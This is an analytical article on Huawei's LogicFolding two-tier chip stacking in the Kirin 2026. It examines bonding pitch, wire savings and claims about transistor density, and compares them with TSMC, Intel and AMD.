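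Hutcheson thinks any electrical engineer would already know He Tingbo's basic point, that speed depends on more than the size of transistors. According to the newsletter, Huawei "has just learned Electrical Engineering and now wants to teach the world". He also considers LogicFolding to be advanced packaging under a new brand. Packaging is the stage at which manufacturers connect finished chips to one another and to the rest of the system. He compares the history of chips to that of land in the American West, where owners divided ranches into house lots, then smaller lots, and finally built upwards. Memory makers already stack chips to make high-bandwidth memory, which is used beside AI processors. For stacked logic, Hutcheson points to IBM and to CMOS 2.0, a programme of the Belgian research institute imec.

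Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, was more polite. According to IMD, he told journalists in Taipei that raising density without a smaller node was a solid approach, but that TSMC had been developing the relevant stacking and packaging techniques for a decade. According to a translated news report in the SemiWiki discussion, he called it a breakthrough for Huawei but no threat to TSMC. Huang has an interest in the matter, since Nvidia competes with Huawei in AI chips and TSMC makes Nvidia's, but the TSMC products he was referring to do exist.

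Caixin's *Huawei’s Chip Design Vision Faces Reality Check* (2026) lists several chip-stacking technologies. TSMC deployed its 3D Fabric technology around 2016. In 2021 AMD released 3D V-Cache, which places an extra layer of fast memory on top of a processor. Intel's Foveros stacks different parts of a processor. An early Foveros chip, Lakefield, appeared in only two consumer products before Intel withdrew it, and Caixin blames heat and cost.

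The closest forerunner of LogicFolding is a design that never became a product. In *Die Stacking (3D) Microarchitecture* (2006), Bryan Black and colleagues at Intel divided the blocks of a high-performance processor between two stacked dies, so that blocks that exchange data would be closer together. In simulations, the shorter wires raised performance by 15% and lowered power by 15%, but the chip's hottest point became 14 °C hotter. When the researchers reduced the voltage until the stacked processor ran no hotter than the flat one, it still performed 8% better and used 34% less power.

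Twenty years later, He's account of her own chip is much the same. Stacking shortens the wires, so signals take less time to travel, and the designers give up some of that gain to lower the voltage and control the heat. Huawei was not the first to see that folding a processor could make it both faster and cooler.

Huawei was also not the first to ask engineers at every level to work towards a common goal. The industry calls this system-technology co-optimisation, which means choosing the manufacturing process, packaging and architecture together instead of one after another. He lists the term among the keywords of her September paper. Engineers who practise it usually weigh power, performance, area and cost against each other. She puts time above the rest, and this is the narrowest and most defensible sense in which the principle is new.

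### What Huawei adds

The engineering has a better claim to being new than the principle. AMD's stacked cache puts one complete block on top of another, and Intel's 2006 design also moved whole blocks. LogicFolding splits a single circuit across layers, so a signal can change layers on its way from one flip-flop to the next. This requires far more vertical links, because a processor has many more connections inside its blocks than between them.

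In some of the most advanced commercial logic chips, according to He, the links between layers are about 10 micrometres apart, which allows at most a million of them on 100 square millimetres. Huawei's chip spaces them 1.5 micrometres apart, so the same area has room for about 44 times as many (10 ÷ 1.5, squared). The new Kirin has 50 million links, according to He, and 10 to 15% of them carry signals. Even 10%, or five million, is several times the maximum for 100 square millimetres at the older spacing.

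Bonding this fine already exists in camera sensors, whose makers have joined whole wafers with direct copper connections for about a decade, some at spacings of a few micrometres. Processor logic divided this way, in a chip that Huawei sells in large numbers, is less tolerant of faults, because one faulty link can break a calculation, whereas a camera can lose a pixel without anyone noticing.

Hutcheson objects that stacked logic has been around for five decades and has made little headway because of cost and heat. If so, his objection helps Huawei, because thinking of the idea was never the hard part, and a company that ships it in a phone has done something the earlier proposals did not. He also regards China's chip-design software as a serious unknown, since dividing a circuit between layers requires tools that can plan both at once, and he thinks the country's toolmakers could become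 a major disruptive force. IMD, looking at management, similarly judges that Huawei combined known techniques and that the rare skill was getting so many teams and suppliers to work toward one goal.

He Tingbo replies that sceptics look for novelty in the wrong place when they see the same transistors as before and conclude that nothing fundamental has changed. She argues that the integrated circuit mattered as much as the transistor, although it joined existing kinds of components on one piece of silicon. The comparison is fair up to a point, but it makes the case for LogicFolding depend on how the circuits are arranged, which is already disputed. The headline of *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) mentions a teardown that found mostly cache and input-output circuits in the lower layer. The more of that layer is cache,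 the closer the chip comes to what AMD was already selling in 2021.

### Did Qualcomm license LogicFolding?

In October 2026, Huawei briefly seemed to have a licence from a leading American chip designer, which would suggest that it has something its competitors want. On 5 October, Huawei (2026) announced a multi-year agreement with Qualcomm to license each other's patents in a range of fields. Yicai Global's *Huawei, Qualcomm Ink Multi-Year Patent Deal Covering 5G, AI* (2026) reports that Qualcomm will also buy some of Huawei's US patents. Regulators still have to approve the transaction.

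The same day, Bloomberg's *Qualcomm Licenses Patents on Huawei's LogicFolding Chip Tech* (2026) reported that the agreement covered the patents behind LogicFolding and helped to validate Huawei's chipmaking. Bloomberg cites a Huawei spokesperson on the scope of the deal, but that sentence lists 5G devices, AI services, optics and networks, and does not mention folding.

Qualcomm rejected the report on 6 October. In a statement on its website, which IT之家's *高通官网发布与华为专利许可协议补充声明* (2026) reproduces in Chinese, the company said claims linking the agreement to logic-folding technology were untrue. It also denied being the net payer and said the terms were confidential. Tom's Hardware still ran Downing's article the next day, with the licence in its headline.

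Neither company has publicly confirmed Bloomberg's story, and one has explicitly denied it, so it cannot count as evidence that Qualcomm values LogicFolding. Even a confirmed cross-licence would be weak evidence, because companies that exchange whole patent portfolios often do so to avoid lawsuits, without judging each patent on its merits.

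## How does LogicFolding put one circuit on two layers of silicon?

LogicFolding, in He's definition, is a methodology that "partitions digital, analog, and memory circuits across vertically stacked active ...". A tier is a layer of working transistors together with its wiring. The Kirin 2026, which Huawei sells as the Kirin 9050 Pro, has two. Its designers first had to decide which parts of a circuit go on which tier. The manufacturers then had to join the tiers closely enough for a signal to cross between them mid-calculation.

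### From a flat path to a folded one

Suppose a critical path leaves one flip-flop, passes through twelve gates and ends at the next flip-flop. The sixth and seventh gates are 300 micrometres apart because other circuits occupy the space between them. On a flat chip, the designer can bring the two gates together only by moving something else further away. With a second tier, the designer can place the seventh gate directly over the sixth. The signal then travels through the wiring of its own tier and across the bond to the transistors on the other tier, so a few micrometres of vertical metal replace the long wire. He writes that designers can treat the boundary between the tiers almost as one more layer of metal.

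Huawei's engineers started with the CPU, graphics unit, AI unit and signal processor, the busiest blocks of the phone processor. According to He, they looked for the longest, slowest and most power-hungry horizontal routes in each block, then laid the block out again on two tiers. The result is deliberately conservative, according to the May paper, because they folded only selected critical paths.

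Simple geometry shows how much wire a fold can save. A square block with sides of length s has an area of s². Spread evenly over n tiers, it needs only s²/n on each, so its sides shrink to s/√n. If every wire shrinks in proportion, the saving is

1 − 1/√n

which is 29% for two tiers, 42% for three and 50% for four. Each extra tier saves less than the one before. A path whose two ends land on top of each other can gain far more than the average, while a wire between neighbouring gates gains almost nothing.

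Designers cannot plan such a layout by hand, and ordinary design software is built for flat chips. Full folding needs software that assigns individual cells, the ready-made gates used to build logic, to one of the two tiers, then places them all in a shared volume and checks the timing of every path that crosses the bond. Huawei has written preliminary tools for this. He calls a complete set the most important investment of the next decade, which suggests that the present tools fall well short.

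### Joining the wafers

A foundry makes the two tiers on separate, ordinary wafers, which are silicon discs that each hold hundreds of chips. It finishes each wafer with a flat layer of silicon oxide, an insulator, dotted with small copper pads. Hybrid bonding then joins the two faces without solder. It is called hybrid because it joins both insulator and metal in one process.

Manufacturers usually polish the copper pads to a few nanometres below the surrounding oxide so that the oxide surfaces touch first. A machine then aligns the wafers, presses them together and slowly heats them. Chemical bonds form between the oxide surfaces, which merge into a single insulating layer. Copper expands more than oxide when heated, so the facing pads push against each other and fuse into continuous metal.

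Many older stacks connect their layers with microbumps, which are tiny beads of solder. Epoch AI, a research institute that has analysed Huawei's chip plans, considers microbumps too large and too sparse for splitting logic whose timing is critical. Intel's *Foveros Direct 3D* (2025) says that replacing them with hybrid bonds allows up to ten times as many connections in the same area. Besides camera sensors, manufacturers already use hybrid bonding for high-bandwidth memory, flash memory and AMD's stacked cache, according to *Thermal and Acoustic Measurements of Hybrid Bonding Stacks* (2026).

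Huawei bonds two whole wafers and then cuts the bonded pair into chips, so a faulty die on one wafer can ruin a good die on the other. A manufacturer can instead cut one wafer into dies first and place them one at a time on the other wafer. It can then test the dies, use only the good ones, and combine dies of different sizes.

His reason for the choice is accuracy. Die placement comes from packaging factories, where machines pick up a chip and set it down, and after years of improvement it is still accurate only to about a micrometre. Wafer handling comes from the chip factory, where lithography machines already align successive patterns to within a few nanometres. Bonding two wafers is less precise because wafers bow, taper at the edges and deform under stress, but it starts from a more accurate technology than die placement does.

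B.W. Yang, a professor at National Tsing Hua University, gives export controls as another reason in TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*. Yang says that strict American, Dutch and Japanese controls cover die-placing machines, whereas wafer-bonding machines from the Austrian company EV Group are easier to get. Epoch AI, however, lists both kinds of machine as free of export controls. It also reports that Besi, the leading maker of die-placing bonders, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first six months of 2025 and 45% in the last three months of the year. That makes accuracy the more convincing explanation.

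Huawei's main bottleneck is that it cannot buy EUV machines, but the bonding step does not need them. He reports that the company achieved its pad spacing on far older equipment, from the 40-nanometre generation.

### The gear ratio

Whether a fold saves wire depends on the bonding pitch, the distance between the centres of neighbouring pads. Signals reach the bond through the topmost metal layer, where wires in a typical logic process repeat every 720 nanometres. He calls the ratio of these two distances the gear ratio. For the Kirin 2026 it is

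1.5 µm / 0.72 µm ≈ 2.1

At a ratio of 1, every wire can connect to a pad where it already runs. Wires have to spread out to reach the pads when the ratio is higher, which adds back some of the length that folding was meant to remove.

Take 100 parallel wires that all need to cross the bond at the same place. Side by side, they are 72 micrometres wide. Pads 1.5 micrometres apart fit 48 to a row across that width, so 100 wires need slightly more than two rows. Pads 9 micrometres apart fit only eight to a row, so the same wires need more than twelve rows, which extend over more than 100 micrometres. In general, for a bonding pitch p and a wire pitch w, the wires need about p/w rows, and the rows are p apart. The field of pads therefore has a depth of

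p² / w

By this estimate, the detour is about 3 micrometres at Huawei's pitch and 112 micrometres at a pitch of 9 micrometres, because it grows with the square of the pitch. On a route of a few hundred micrometres, a 112-micrometre detour would cancel much of the saving. Widely spaced pads do less harm if only a few signals have to cross between the layers.

He knows of no exact formula for the right pitch. Huawei's engineers found theirs by comparing designs, and concluded that the gear ratio should stay below about 3, which means pads no more than about 2 micrometres apart. A pitch of 1.5 micrometres already works well, and finer pitches would work better.

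### Alignment, vias and spares

Because the pads are so close together, Huawei requires a misalignment of less than 0.5 micrometres. He gives no pad size, but if each pad is half as wide as the pitch, it measures 0.75 micrometres. Shifting one wafer by 0.5 micrometres would then leave facing pads overlapping by only a third of their width, and would bring each pad within 0.25 micrometres of the wrong pad on the other wafer.

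Staying within that limit across a whole wafer is difficult. Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million for each degree, so if one 300-millimetre wafer is one degree warmer than the other, its edge is about 0.4 micrometres too far out, which alone would use up most of the allowance.

He's count of 50 million vertical links is easy to check against outside measurements. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) reports that photographs by the analysis firm Kurnal Insights show two dies, each 11.13 by 10.84 millimetres. Wafer-to-wafer bonding requires dies of equal size. A complete grid of pads 1.5 micrometres apart would fit 53.6 million pads in that area, so He's count means that pads cover nearly the whole chip.

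He does not explain the purpose of the 85 to 90% of links that carry no signals. Some must supply power, and some are probably spares. Chipmakers also commonly add unused pads to keep the copper density even, which helps the surface stay flat during polishing.

Bond pads connect the tiers only to each other. The wafers lie face to face, with their wiring on the inside, so power and signals from outside have to pass through the silicon of one tier. The vertical conductors that carry them, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), are less than 1.5 micrometres wide and less than 6 micrometres apart in Huawei's design. Each via also needs a margin without transistors, because the metal strains the crystal around it. He also gives less than 1.5 micrometres for this keep-out zone. If the margin applies on every side, one via can block a square 4.5 micrometres across, enough for about 3,000 transistors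 at the density of the previous Kirin.

Vias also take up space that wires could use. In the Kirin 2026, they end one layer below the top metal, so they pass through nearly all the wiring layers and block routes there.

With so many connections, some will fail. He Tingbo reports a failure rate of under 100 per million for the vias and a repair rate of 99.9%. A hypothetical chip with 100,000 vias would have fewer than ten faulty ones on average, and spare connections would replace nearly all of them. At most about one chip in a hundred would still contain an unrepaired fault. She claims a yield of about 100% with this redundancy. The figure appears alongside the bonding and via specifications, so it probably describes the vertical connections, not the share of finished chips that work.

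### When a fold pays

Under He's condition, folding helps only if shorter wires and a denser layout save more time than the vertical links add. She does not publish the delay of a link, but suppose one crossing delays a signal as much as 10 micrometres of ordinary wire. A path that loses 100 micrometres of wire and crosses once then saves the equivalent of 90 micrometres, or 80 if it has to cross back. Shortening a 30-micrometre connection by 29% saves less than 9 micrometres, but the crossing adds the equivalent of 10, so folding makes the connection slower and a designer would keep the two gates it connects on the same tier.

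Huawei folded selectively because most connections in a processor are too short to meet this condition. The condition becomes easier to meet as pads shrink, because smaller pads have less capacitance and require shorter detours.

Differences between the wafers can reduce the gain. On a flat chip, neighbouring transistors are usually similar, so the logic and its clock circuits are fast or slow together. The two tiers of a folded chip may come from different production batches, or even different process nodes, so the transistors on one may switch noticeably faster than those on the other.

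He expects this to cause the most trouble in the clock network and in hold times. The hold time is the short period after a clock tick during which a flip-flop's input must stay steady. If a flip-flop on the fast tier sends a value to one on the slow tier, where the clock tick arrives late, the new value can arrive before the receiving flip-flop has safely stored the old one. Slowing the clock fixes a path that is too slow, but it doesn't fix a hold failure, because the new value is sent and the old one stored on the same tick. Designers have to add delay or safety margin, or build in a way to adjust the circuit after manufacture.

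### What happened to the wires

In September, He reported that wires on folded paths were 20% shorter in typical cores and up to 70% shorter on some critical paths. The May paper gives a reduction of about 30% for a representative core, which is almost exactly the saving from an even fold. However, Silicon Semiconductor reports the keynote's 30% as a reduction in clock wiring. That fits the September paper, in which one block's clock wiring shrank by 28%. The 20% figure is therefore probably the better one for ordinary signals.

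A 20% saving in wire length is consistent with the higher clock speed. If wires cause half the delay of a critical path, and their delay falls in proportion to their length, 20% less wire shortens the path's delay by 10% and allows an 11% faster clock. Huawei reports a gain of nearly 13% for its performance core. Folding may not account for all of this gain, because Huawei also adjusted the timing of the clock on finished chips. He says this adjustment independently added more than 5% to the processor's performance. Engineers could make the same kind of adjustment on a flat chip.

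The clock network changed more. It branches from one source to every flip-flop in a block, with amplifiers called buffers along the way. The clock signal should reach all the flip-flops at the same moment, and designers must leave a margin in every cycle for any difference in arrival time, known as skew. Folding reduced the skew by 25% on the representative core.

On the block with 28% less clock wiring, the number of buffers fell 56%, from 43,600 to 19,000. With the same spacing between buffers, the block would still have needed about 31,000. He does not explain the difference. A smaller block probably needs fewer levels of branching, and designers can also leave out buffers that only slowed the shorter branches to match the longer ones.

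Memory should be well suited to folding because its wires are long and regular. In a block of SRAM, a word line selects a row of storage cells, and bit lines carry the contents of that row to the edge of the block. Splitting the block between tiers shortens these lines and brings the memory closer to the processor that uses it. Huawei reports that operating frequency increased by over 40%.

At a 40% higher frequency, each access takes 71% of its former time. If wires and communication took up 70% of that former time, the low end of Huawei's keynote figure, and the rest stayed the same, wire delay must have fallen by about 41%. An even fold makes the lines 29% shorter, which would reduce their delay by 29% if delay grows in proportion to length, or by 50% if it grows with the square of length. The 41% reduction lies between the two, so the reported gain is plausible.

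Huawei also folded part of the on-chip network that carries data between blocks, and reduced its footprint by 55%. Dividing the network between two tiers would by itself have saved 50%. Each tier takes up 45% of the old footprint, so together they use 90% of the old silicon area. The circuit itself must therefore have shrunk by about a tenth, perhaps because it needed fewer buffers.

These are all Huawei's own figures, and He does not name the cores and blocks behind most of them. The figures are credible because their sizes match what the geometry predicts, but they would be equally credible if Huawei had reported only its best block.

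### Huawei's pitch beside TSMC's and Intel's

He compares the Kirin with advanced commercial chips whose links are about 10 micrometres apart. That figure is fairly accurate for current products, but newer manufacturing processes allow closer spacing. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC SoIC 3D stacking roadmap outlines path from 6-micron pitches today*, TSMC offered 9-micrometre spacing in 2023, reached 6 in 2025 and plans 4.5 by 2029. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Foundry Roadmap Update* gives 9 micrometres for AMD's stacked cache and less than 5 for a process that Intel is developing. Intel's Clearwater Forest server processor uses 9, according to the market researcher TrendForce.

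| Process or product | Bonding pitch | Pads that fit on 1 mm² |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC in 2023, AMD's stacked cache, Intel's Clearwater Forest | 9 µm | 12,000 |
| TSMC in 2025 | 6 µm | 28,000 |
| Intel 18A-PT, planned | under 5 µm | over 40,000 |
| TSMC in 2029, planned | 4.5 µm | 49,000 |
| Huawei's Kirin 2026 | 1.5 µm | 444,000 |

TSMC (2026) promises that stacking its A14 chips in 2029 will provide 1.8 times as many connections per area as stacking its N2 chips. That matches the reduction in pitch from 6 to 4.5 micrometres, since (6/4.5)² is 1.78. Huawei's present pitch would still allow nine times as many pads per area as TSMC's 4.5-micrometre pitch.

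The difference is smaller for connections that carry signals. Tom's Hardware, citing the chip designer Broadcom, gives a density of 14,000 signals per square millimetre when two dies lie face to face, and only 1,500 when one die's wiring faces the other's back and signals have to pass through TSVs. Huawei's 5 to 7.5 million signal links average 41,000 to 62,000 per square millimetre over the whole chip. This is roughly three to four and a half times Broadcom's face-to-face figure, although Huawei's pads are 36 times as dense as pads at a 9-micrometre pitch.

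Huawei's pitch is also finer partly because it bonds whole wafers. AMD's cache and Intel's planned process use smaller dies placed on larger ones, which lets a company mix parts but requires coarser pads. Huawei gave up that flexibility to get enough connections for logic split across two layers.

### Folded logic and stacked memory

Fujitsu's Monaka, a data-centre processor that Broadcom is helping to build, stacks logic on memory instead. Its 144 processor cores sit on four upper dies made in TSMC's 2-nanometre process, each face to face with a lower die that holds added SRAM cache and is made in an older process. The companies use a 9-micrometre pitch, although TSMC offers a finer one. Tom's Hardware reports that they avoided stacking logic on logic because of the added complexity and heat, and that none of TSMC's customers has yet adopted that approach.

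A pitch of 9 micrometres is enough for such a design because a processor and its outer cache exchange data through a defined interface. Flip-flops can hold each request before it crosses between the dies, and an access may take many clock cycles, so a small extra delay at the bond hardly matters. Engineers can design the two dies separately and test each before joining them. They can also easily replace a faulty memory cell with a spare.

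Folded logic loses most of these advantages. A signal has to leave a flip-flop, cross the bond, pass through more gates and reach the next flip-flop within one clock cycle of about 320 picoseconds. Neither tier contains the complete circuit, so testing one before bonding reveals less about whether the finished chip will work. Epoch AI considers active logic much harder to stack than memory, which runs cooler and tolerates defects better.

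It is uncertain how far the first Kirin goes beyond stacked memory. IT之家 describes one of the chip's dies as computing logic and the other as SRAM and cache. Bùi likens the arrangement to AMD's stacked cache in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*. He's definition of LogicFolding includes memory circuits, so it can cover a chip with most of its logic on one tier and most of its memory on the other. Folding a chip this way could still shorten critical paths, because a processor core reads its innermost cache within a few cycles and often has to wait for it.

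Dividing ordinary logic gate by gate is more ambitious, and the first chip's bonding pitch may not be fine enough for it. TechSoda reports that the July version of He's paper predicts designers will move from dividing whole blocks to dividing individual cells once the bonding pitch matches the pitch of the top metal wires. That requires a gear ratio of 1, and the Kirin 2026's ratio is 2.1.

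## What does "1.4 nm-equivalent" density mean?

Stacking two tiers increases a chip's transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre of its outline. Huawei's goal is for its high-end chips to reach a density "equivalent to 14 Å (1.4 nm) processes" by 2031. An ångström (Å) is a tenth of a nanometre.

Meeting the target does not require printing features 1.4 nm wide, and foundries that use such names don't print features that small either. Intel's 18A process is named for 18 ångströms (1.8 nm), but the closest wires it allows are 32 nm apart, measured from centre to centre. The closest wires in N+3, the SMIC process used to make the Kirin 9030 Pro, are 32.5 nm apart, according to *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a teardown by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

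Fortune considered what it would mean if Huawei could mass-produce 1.4 nm semiconductors, which would be much harder than what Huawei announced. A company can reach a high density with 7 nm-class transistors if it stacks enough of them, so Huawei's target is more or less impressive depending on how Huawei counts transistors and over what area.

### Two transistors per gate line

He calculates density, in millions of transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²), with the formula

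density = 2 / (gate pitch × cell height)

The standard cells that make up a chip's logic sit in rows of equal height. The transistors' gates cross each row as parallel lines, and the gate pitch is the distance from one line to the next. Each line normally controls two transistors, one n-type and one p-type. A rectangle one gate pitch wide and one cell high therefore holds two transistors at most.

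Huawei has evidently not exaggerated how small its cells are. Ahmad and Wagner's team sliced through a Kirin 9030 Pro and measured a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 228 nm. A rectangle of that size has an area of 12,996 nm², which gives a density of 154 MTr/mm², compared with Huawei's figure of 155. For N+2, the process SMIC used for Huawei's phone chips in 2023 and 2024, the same measurements imply a pitch of 63 nm and a height of 252 nm, or 126 MTr/mm². KOCPC's *Huawei’s latest 2026 Kirin paper claims a process node of only 1.5μm* (2026) lists the same figure for both years in Huawei's roadmap.

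Real cells don't reach the maximum. A two-input NAND gate has four transistors on two gate lines, and needs about one more gate pitch to insulate it from its neighbour. That makes four transistors in three pitches, or 1.33 per pitch, while Huawei's formula assumes 2. For a chip made only of NAND gates, the formula would give 1.5 times the actual density.

The industry's usual measure, called the Bohr metric after Intel engineer Mark Bohr, is a weighted average of the transistor densities of two cells. A two-input NAND gate counts for 60% and a scan flip-flop (a flip-flop with extra circuitry for testing) for 40%. The scan flip-flop is much larger, so it loses a smaller share of its width to insulation. On N+3, the NAND gate alone would give 103 MTr/mm², but the weighted average is 113.4. Huawei's formula gives a density about 1.36 times as high as the usual measure.

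Wu Zihao of Ronghe Semiconductor Consulting found the same discrepancy. Caixin's *Huawei’s Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026) reports his estimate that Huawei's method inflates density by 35.7%, and that the folded Kirin 2026 would otherwise have 175 MTr/mm² instead of 238. Huawei published its formula and uses it for both old and new chips, so the choice of formula does not affect the percentage gain between them. But comparing 238 with a foundry's figure calculated the other way is misleading.

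Neither formula gives the number of transistors in an actual square millimetre. He puts the area utilisation of the Kirin design at 68%, because designers leave gaps between cells for wiring. At that utilisation, the flat chip's 155 MTr/mm² falls to about 105 MTr/mm² in practice.

### The step from 155 to 238

Density rose by 53.5% between the Kirin 9030 Pro and the Kirin 2026, from 155 to 238 MTr/mm². Both of He's papers round the increase up to 55%. Some reports, such as Gizmochina's *Huawei previews Kirin 2026 chip with higher transistor density and efficiency* (2026), apply the 53.5% to the number of transistors instead, but the new chip is also smaller. Ahmad and Wagner give about 140 mm² for the old chip, and the new die that Kurnal Insights photographed measures about 121 mm². If the two densities held across both chips, the new one would have about a third more transistors.

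He attributes the whole increase to folding and says the manufacturing process did not change. The formula supports her claim. With a gate pitch of 57 nm, a flat chip would need cells only 147 nm high to reach 238 MTr/mm², about a third shorter than SMIC's 228 nm cells. The figure must therefore count the transistors of both tiers over a single footprint. In September, He confirmed that Huawei measures folded blocks by the projected area of the two-tier stack.

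Two full tiers of N+3 cells would give 310 MTr/mm². The reported figure is 77% of that, and He does not explain how she arrived at it. One tier might be full and the other about half full, which would fit her statement that Huawei folded only selected paths. Or both might be about three quarters full. The published formula has no term for either case.

If both tiers cover the whole footprint, as the equal-sized dies suggest, each averages 119 MTr/mm², 23% less than the previous flat chip. The transistors are no larger, but Huawei fills each layer of silicon less completely.

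Individual blocks also have a smaller footprint but use more silicon in total. TechSoda reports from the July version of the paper that the folded processor core takes up 62.5% of its predecessor's footprint, so its two tiers together use 125% as much silicon. The signal processor takes up 60% of its former footprint and uses 120% as much silicon. Across the whole chip, a given number of transistors needs 65% of the former footprint and 130% as much silicon.

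He compares the jump in density with what Huawei had achieved by shrinking transistors over the previous three years. The roadmap shows a smaller gain for that period, from 126 MTr/mm² in 2023 to 155 in 2025, or 23%. The comparison works only if it starts from an older chip with about 100 MTr/mm².

### N+3 beside Intel's and TSMC's processes

SMIC's N+3 process matters here because each layer Huawei stacks starts as an ordinary flat one. For comparison, Ahmad and Wagner's team also took apart the MediaTek Helio G99, a cheap phone chip that TSMC makes in its N6 process. N6 has the same 57 nm gate pitch but taller cells, at 240 nm, so N+3 is about 5% denser, at 113.4 MTr/mm² against 107.7.

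SMIC achieved this without EUV, which N6 uses for some layers. It shortens the cell by placing each gate's electrical contact directly above the working part of the transistor, and it patterns the lowest wires in a sequence that turns each printed line into four. *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, an analysis by the competing teardown firm TechInsights, found N+3 significantly less scaled than the leading commercial 5 nm processes. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a future SMIC process with 137.8 MTr/mm² would be on a par with N5, TSMC's first 5 nm process. By that estimate, N+3 is about 18% less dense than N5.

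Two reports that cite SemiAnalysis contradict each other on how N+3 compares with Intel's 18A. TechSoda writes that the Kirin 9030 Pro has a 10% higher transistor density than Panther Lake, an Intel laptop processor made on 18A. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* puts N+3 behind 18A by 38%.

The original's 10% refers to the spacing of the lowest wires, which is 32.5 nm in the Kirin and 36 nm in Panther Lake. These wires connect points inside a single cell, and spacing them closely doesn't by itself make the cell small. Intel delivers power through the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front, so it can space the lowest wires farther apart and still fit more transistors into the same area.

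The 38% figure is how much less dense N+3 is than the densest set of standard cells available in 18A. This implies that those cells reach about 183 MTr/mm², 61% more than N+3. Panther Lake relies heavily on larger, faster cells, which Ahmad and Wagner equate with about 164 MTr/mm². N+3 is still 31% below that, so TechSoda's claim is wrong even for the Intel chip it mentions.

The next table puts these processes into both units, using the factor of 1.357 to convert.

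| Process or chip | Layers counted | Usual cell mix (MTr/mm²) | Huawei's formula (MTr/mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | 1 | 108 | 146 |
| SMIC N+3 (Kirin 9030 Pro) | 1 | 113 | 154 |
| TSMC N5 | 1 | about 138 | about 187 |
| Intel 18A, fast cells | 1 | about 164 | about 222 |
| Kirin 2026 | 2 | 175 | 238 |
| Intel 18A, dense cells | 1 | about 183 | about 248 |

Caixin describes the new Kirin's 238 MTr/mm² as matching Intel's 18A. That is nearly right when measured by footprint, since the Kirin's density falls between those of Intel's two sets of cells. But Huawei uses two layers of transistors to reach that density, while Intel uses one.

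### The same count applied to AMD

Ahmad and Wagner object that Huawei's way of counting would make other companies' chips look much denser too. They apply it to AMD's MI450X, an AI processor that stacks a die made in TSMC's N2 process on one made in N3P. Counting both layers over one footprint gives a theoretical density of 460.2 MTr/mm² in 2026. By their calculation, Huawei's roadmap reaches 295 MTr/mm² in 2031.

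They do not say whether the 460.2 figure comes from the usual cell mix or from Huawei's formula. If it comes from the usual mix, AMD's chip is 56% denser than Huawei's target for five years later. If it comes from Huawei's formula, it should be compared with Huawei's own figure of 400, which makes AMD's chip 15% denser.

The number somewhat overstates AMD's density. In the preceding MI350X, the lower dies hold cache, data connections and the on-chip network. If the MI450X is similar, its base die will not be packed with logic cells at the maximum density N3P allows. But Huawei's figure is also a theoretical one for cells, so this comparison is at least as fair to Huawei as Huawei's comparison with a 1.4 nm process is to the foundries.

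The objection applies only to ranking chips by density. Ahmad and Wagner credit LogicFolding with shortening critical paths more than adding a layer of cache does, but they reject the inference that Huawei is catching up with the leading foundries. KOCPC adds that companies with EUV would extend their lead if they stacked their chips in the same way.

### 295 or 400, 2031 or 2035

Published versions of Huawei's target differ in both the number and the year. The numbers differ because they are in different units. Huawei's roadmap gives more than 400 MTr/mm² for 2031. Ahmad and Wagner converted the target to the usual cell mix, which gives 295 (400 divided by 1.357), and TechSoda repeated 295 without mentioning the difference in units. That figure is also easy to confuse with Huawei's 2030 figure of 292, which is in Huawei's own units and corresponds to 215 in the usual ones.

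| Year | Huawei's figure (MTr/mm²) | Increase over the previous year | Usual cell mix (MTr/mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 155 | 23% | 114 |
| 2026 | 238 | 54% | 175 |
| 2027 | 252 | 6% | 186 |
| 2028 | 266 | 6% | 196 |
| 2029 | 277 | 4% | 204 |
| 2030 | 292 | 5% | 215 |
| 2031 | over 400 | at least 37% | at least 295 |

The years are harder to reconcile because He's May paper gives two timelines. Its section on LogicFolding has density rising "toward 400 MTr/mm² and beyond" between 2026 and 2035, while its closing section has density exceeding 400 in 2031. TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* reports that the July version also uses the longer period. The two statements are compatible if Huawei passes 400 in 2031 and density keeps rising, but the first would also allow Huawei to reach 400 much later. Huawei should be judged against the 2031 date because the public announcement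 and the year-by-year roadmap both use it.

Almost all of the planned increase in density comes in two jumps. The first comes from folding in 2026. Density then grows by about 5% a year until 2030 and jumps by more than a third in 2031. Ahmad and Wagner infer that Huawei must be planning a third layer of transistors, some use of EUV, or aggressive further shrinking with DUV.

With two tiers, a density of 400 MTr/mm² requires 200 per tier, or 147 in the usual units, so each tier would have to be denser than TSMC's N5. Three tiers would need only 133 each, or 98 in the usual units, which is less than SMIC's present process achieves on a flat chip. Three fully filled tiers of N+3 would give about 465, so Huawei could in principle meet its "1.4 nm" target without making any transistor smaller than those in the phone it sold in 2025. It would have to fill the tiers to 86%, compared with 77% in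 the Kirin 2026.

TSMC plans to introduce A14, its 1.4 nm-class process, in 2028, according to Caixin. If Huawei's equivalence is correct and its schedule holds, Huawei will match A14's density three years after TSMC. No A14 chip is on sale to measure, so the equivalence is based on estimates. TechSoda attributes the equivalence to SemiAnalysis, but Ahmad and Wagner explain only how Huawei can claim it. They add that the comparison is not like for like.

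TSMC will also offer to stack A14 chips in 2029. If one layer of A14 has about 295 MTr/mm² by the usual measure, two stacked layers would have about 590 by Huawei's method. That is twice Huawei's target, and TSMC would offer it two years earlier. Whether any product reaches that density would depend on TSMC's customers.

### The uses of footprint

Density per footprint is a sensible measure for a phone maker, because the chip shares limited space with the battery and cameras. The move from N+2 to N+3 illustrates what extra density allows. The Kirin 9030 Pro has almost the same area as its predecessor, but Ahmad and Wagner found that it has one more mid-sized processor core, six graphics units instead of four, and larger caches.

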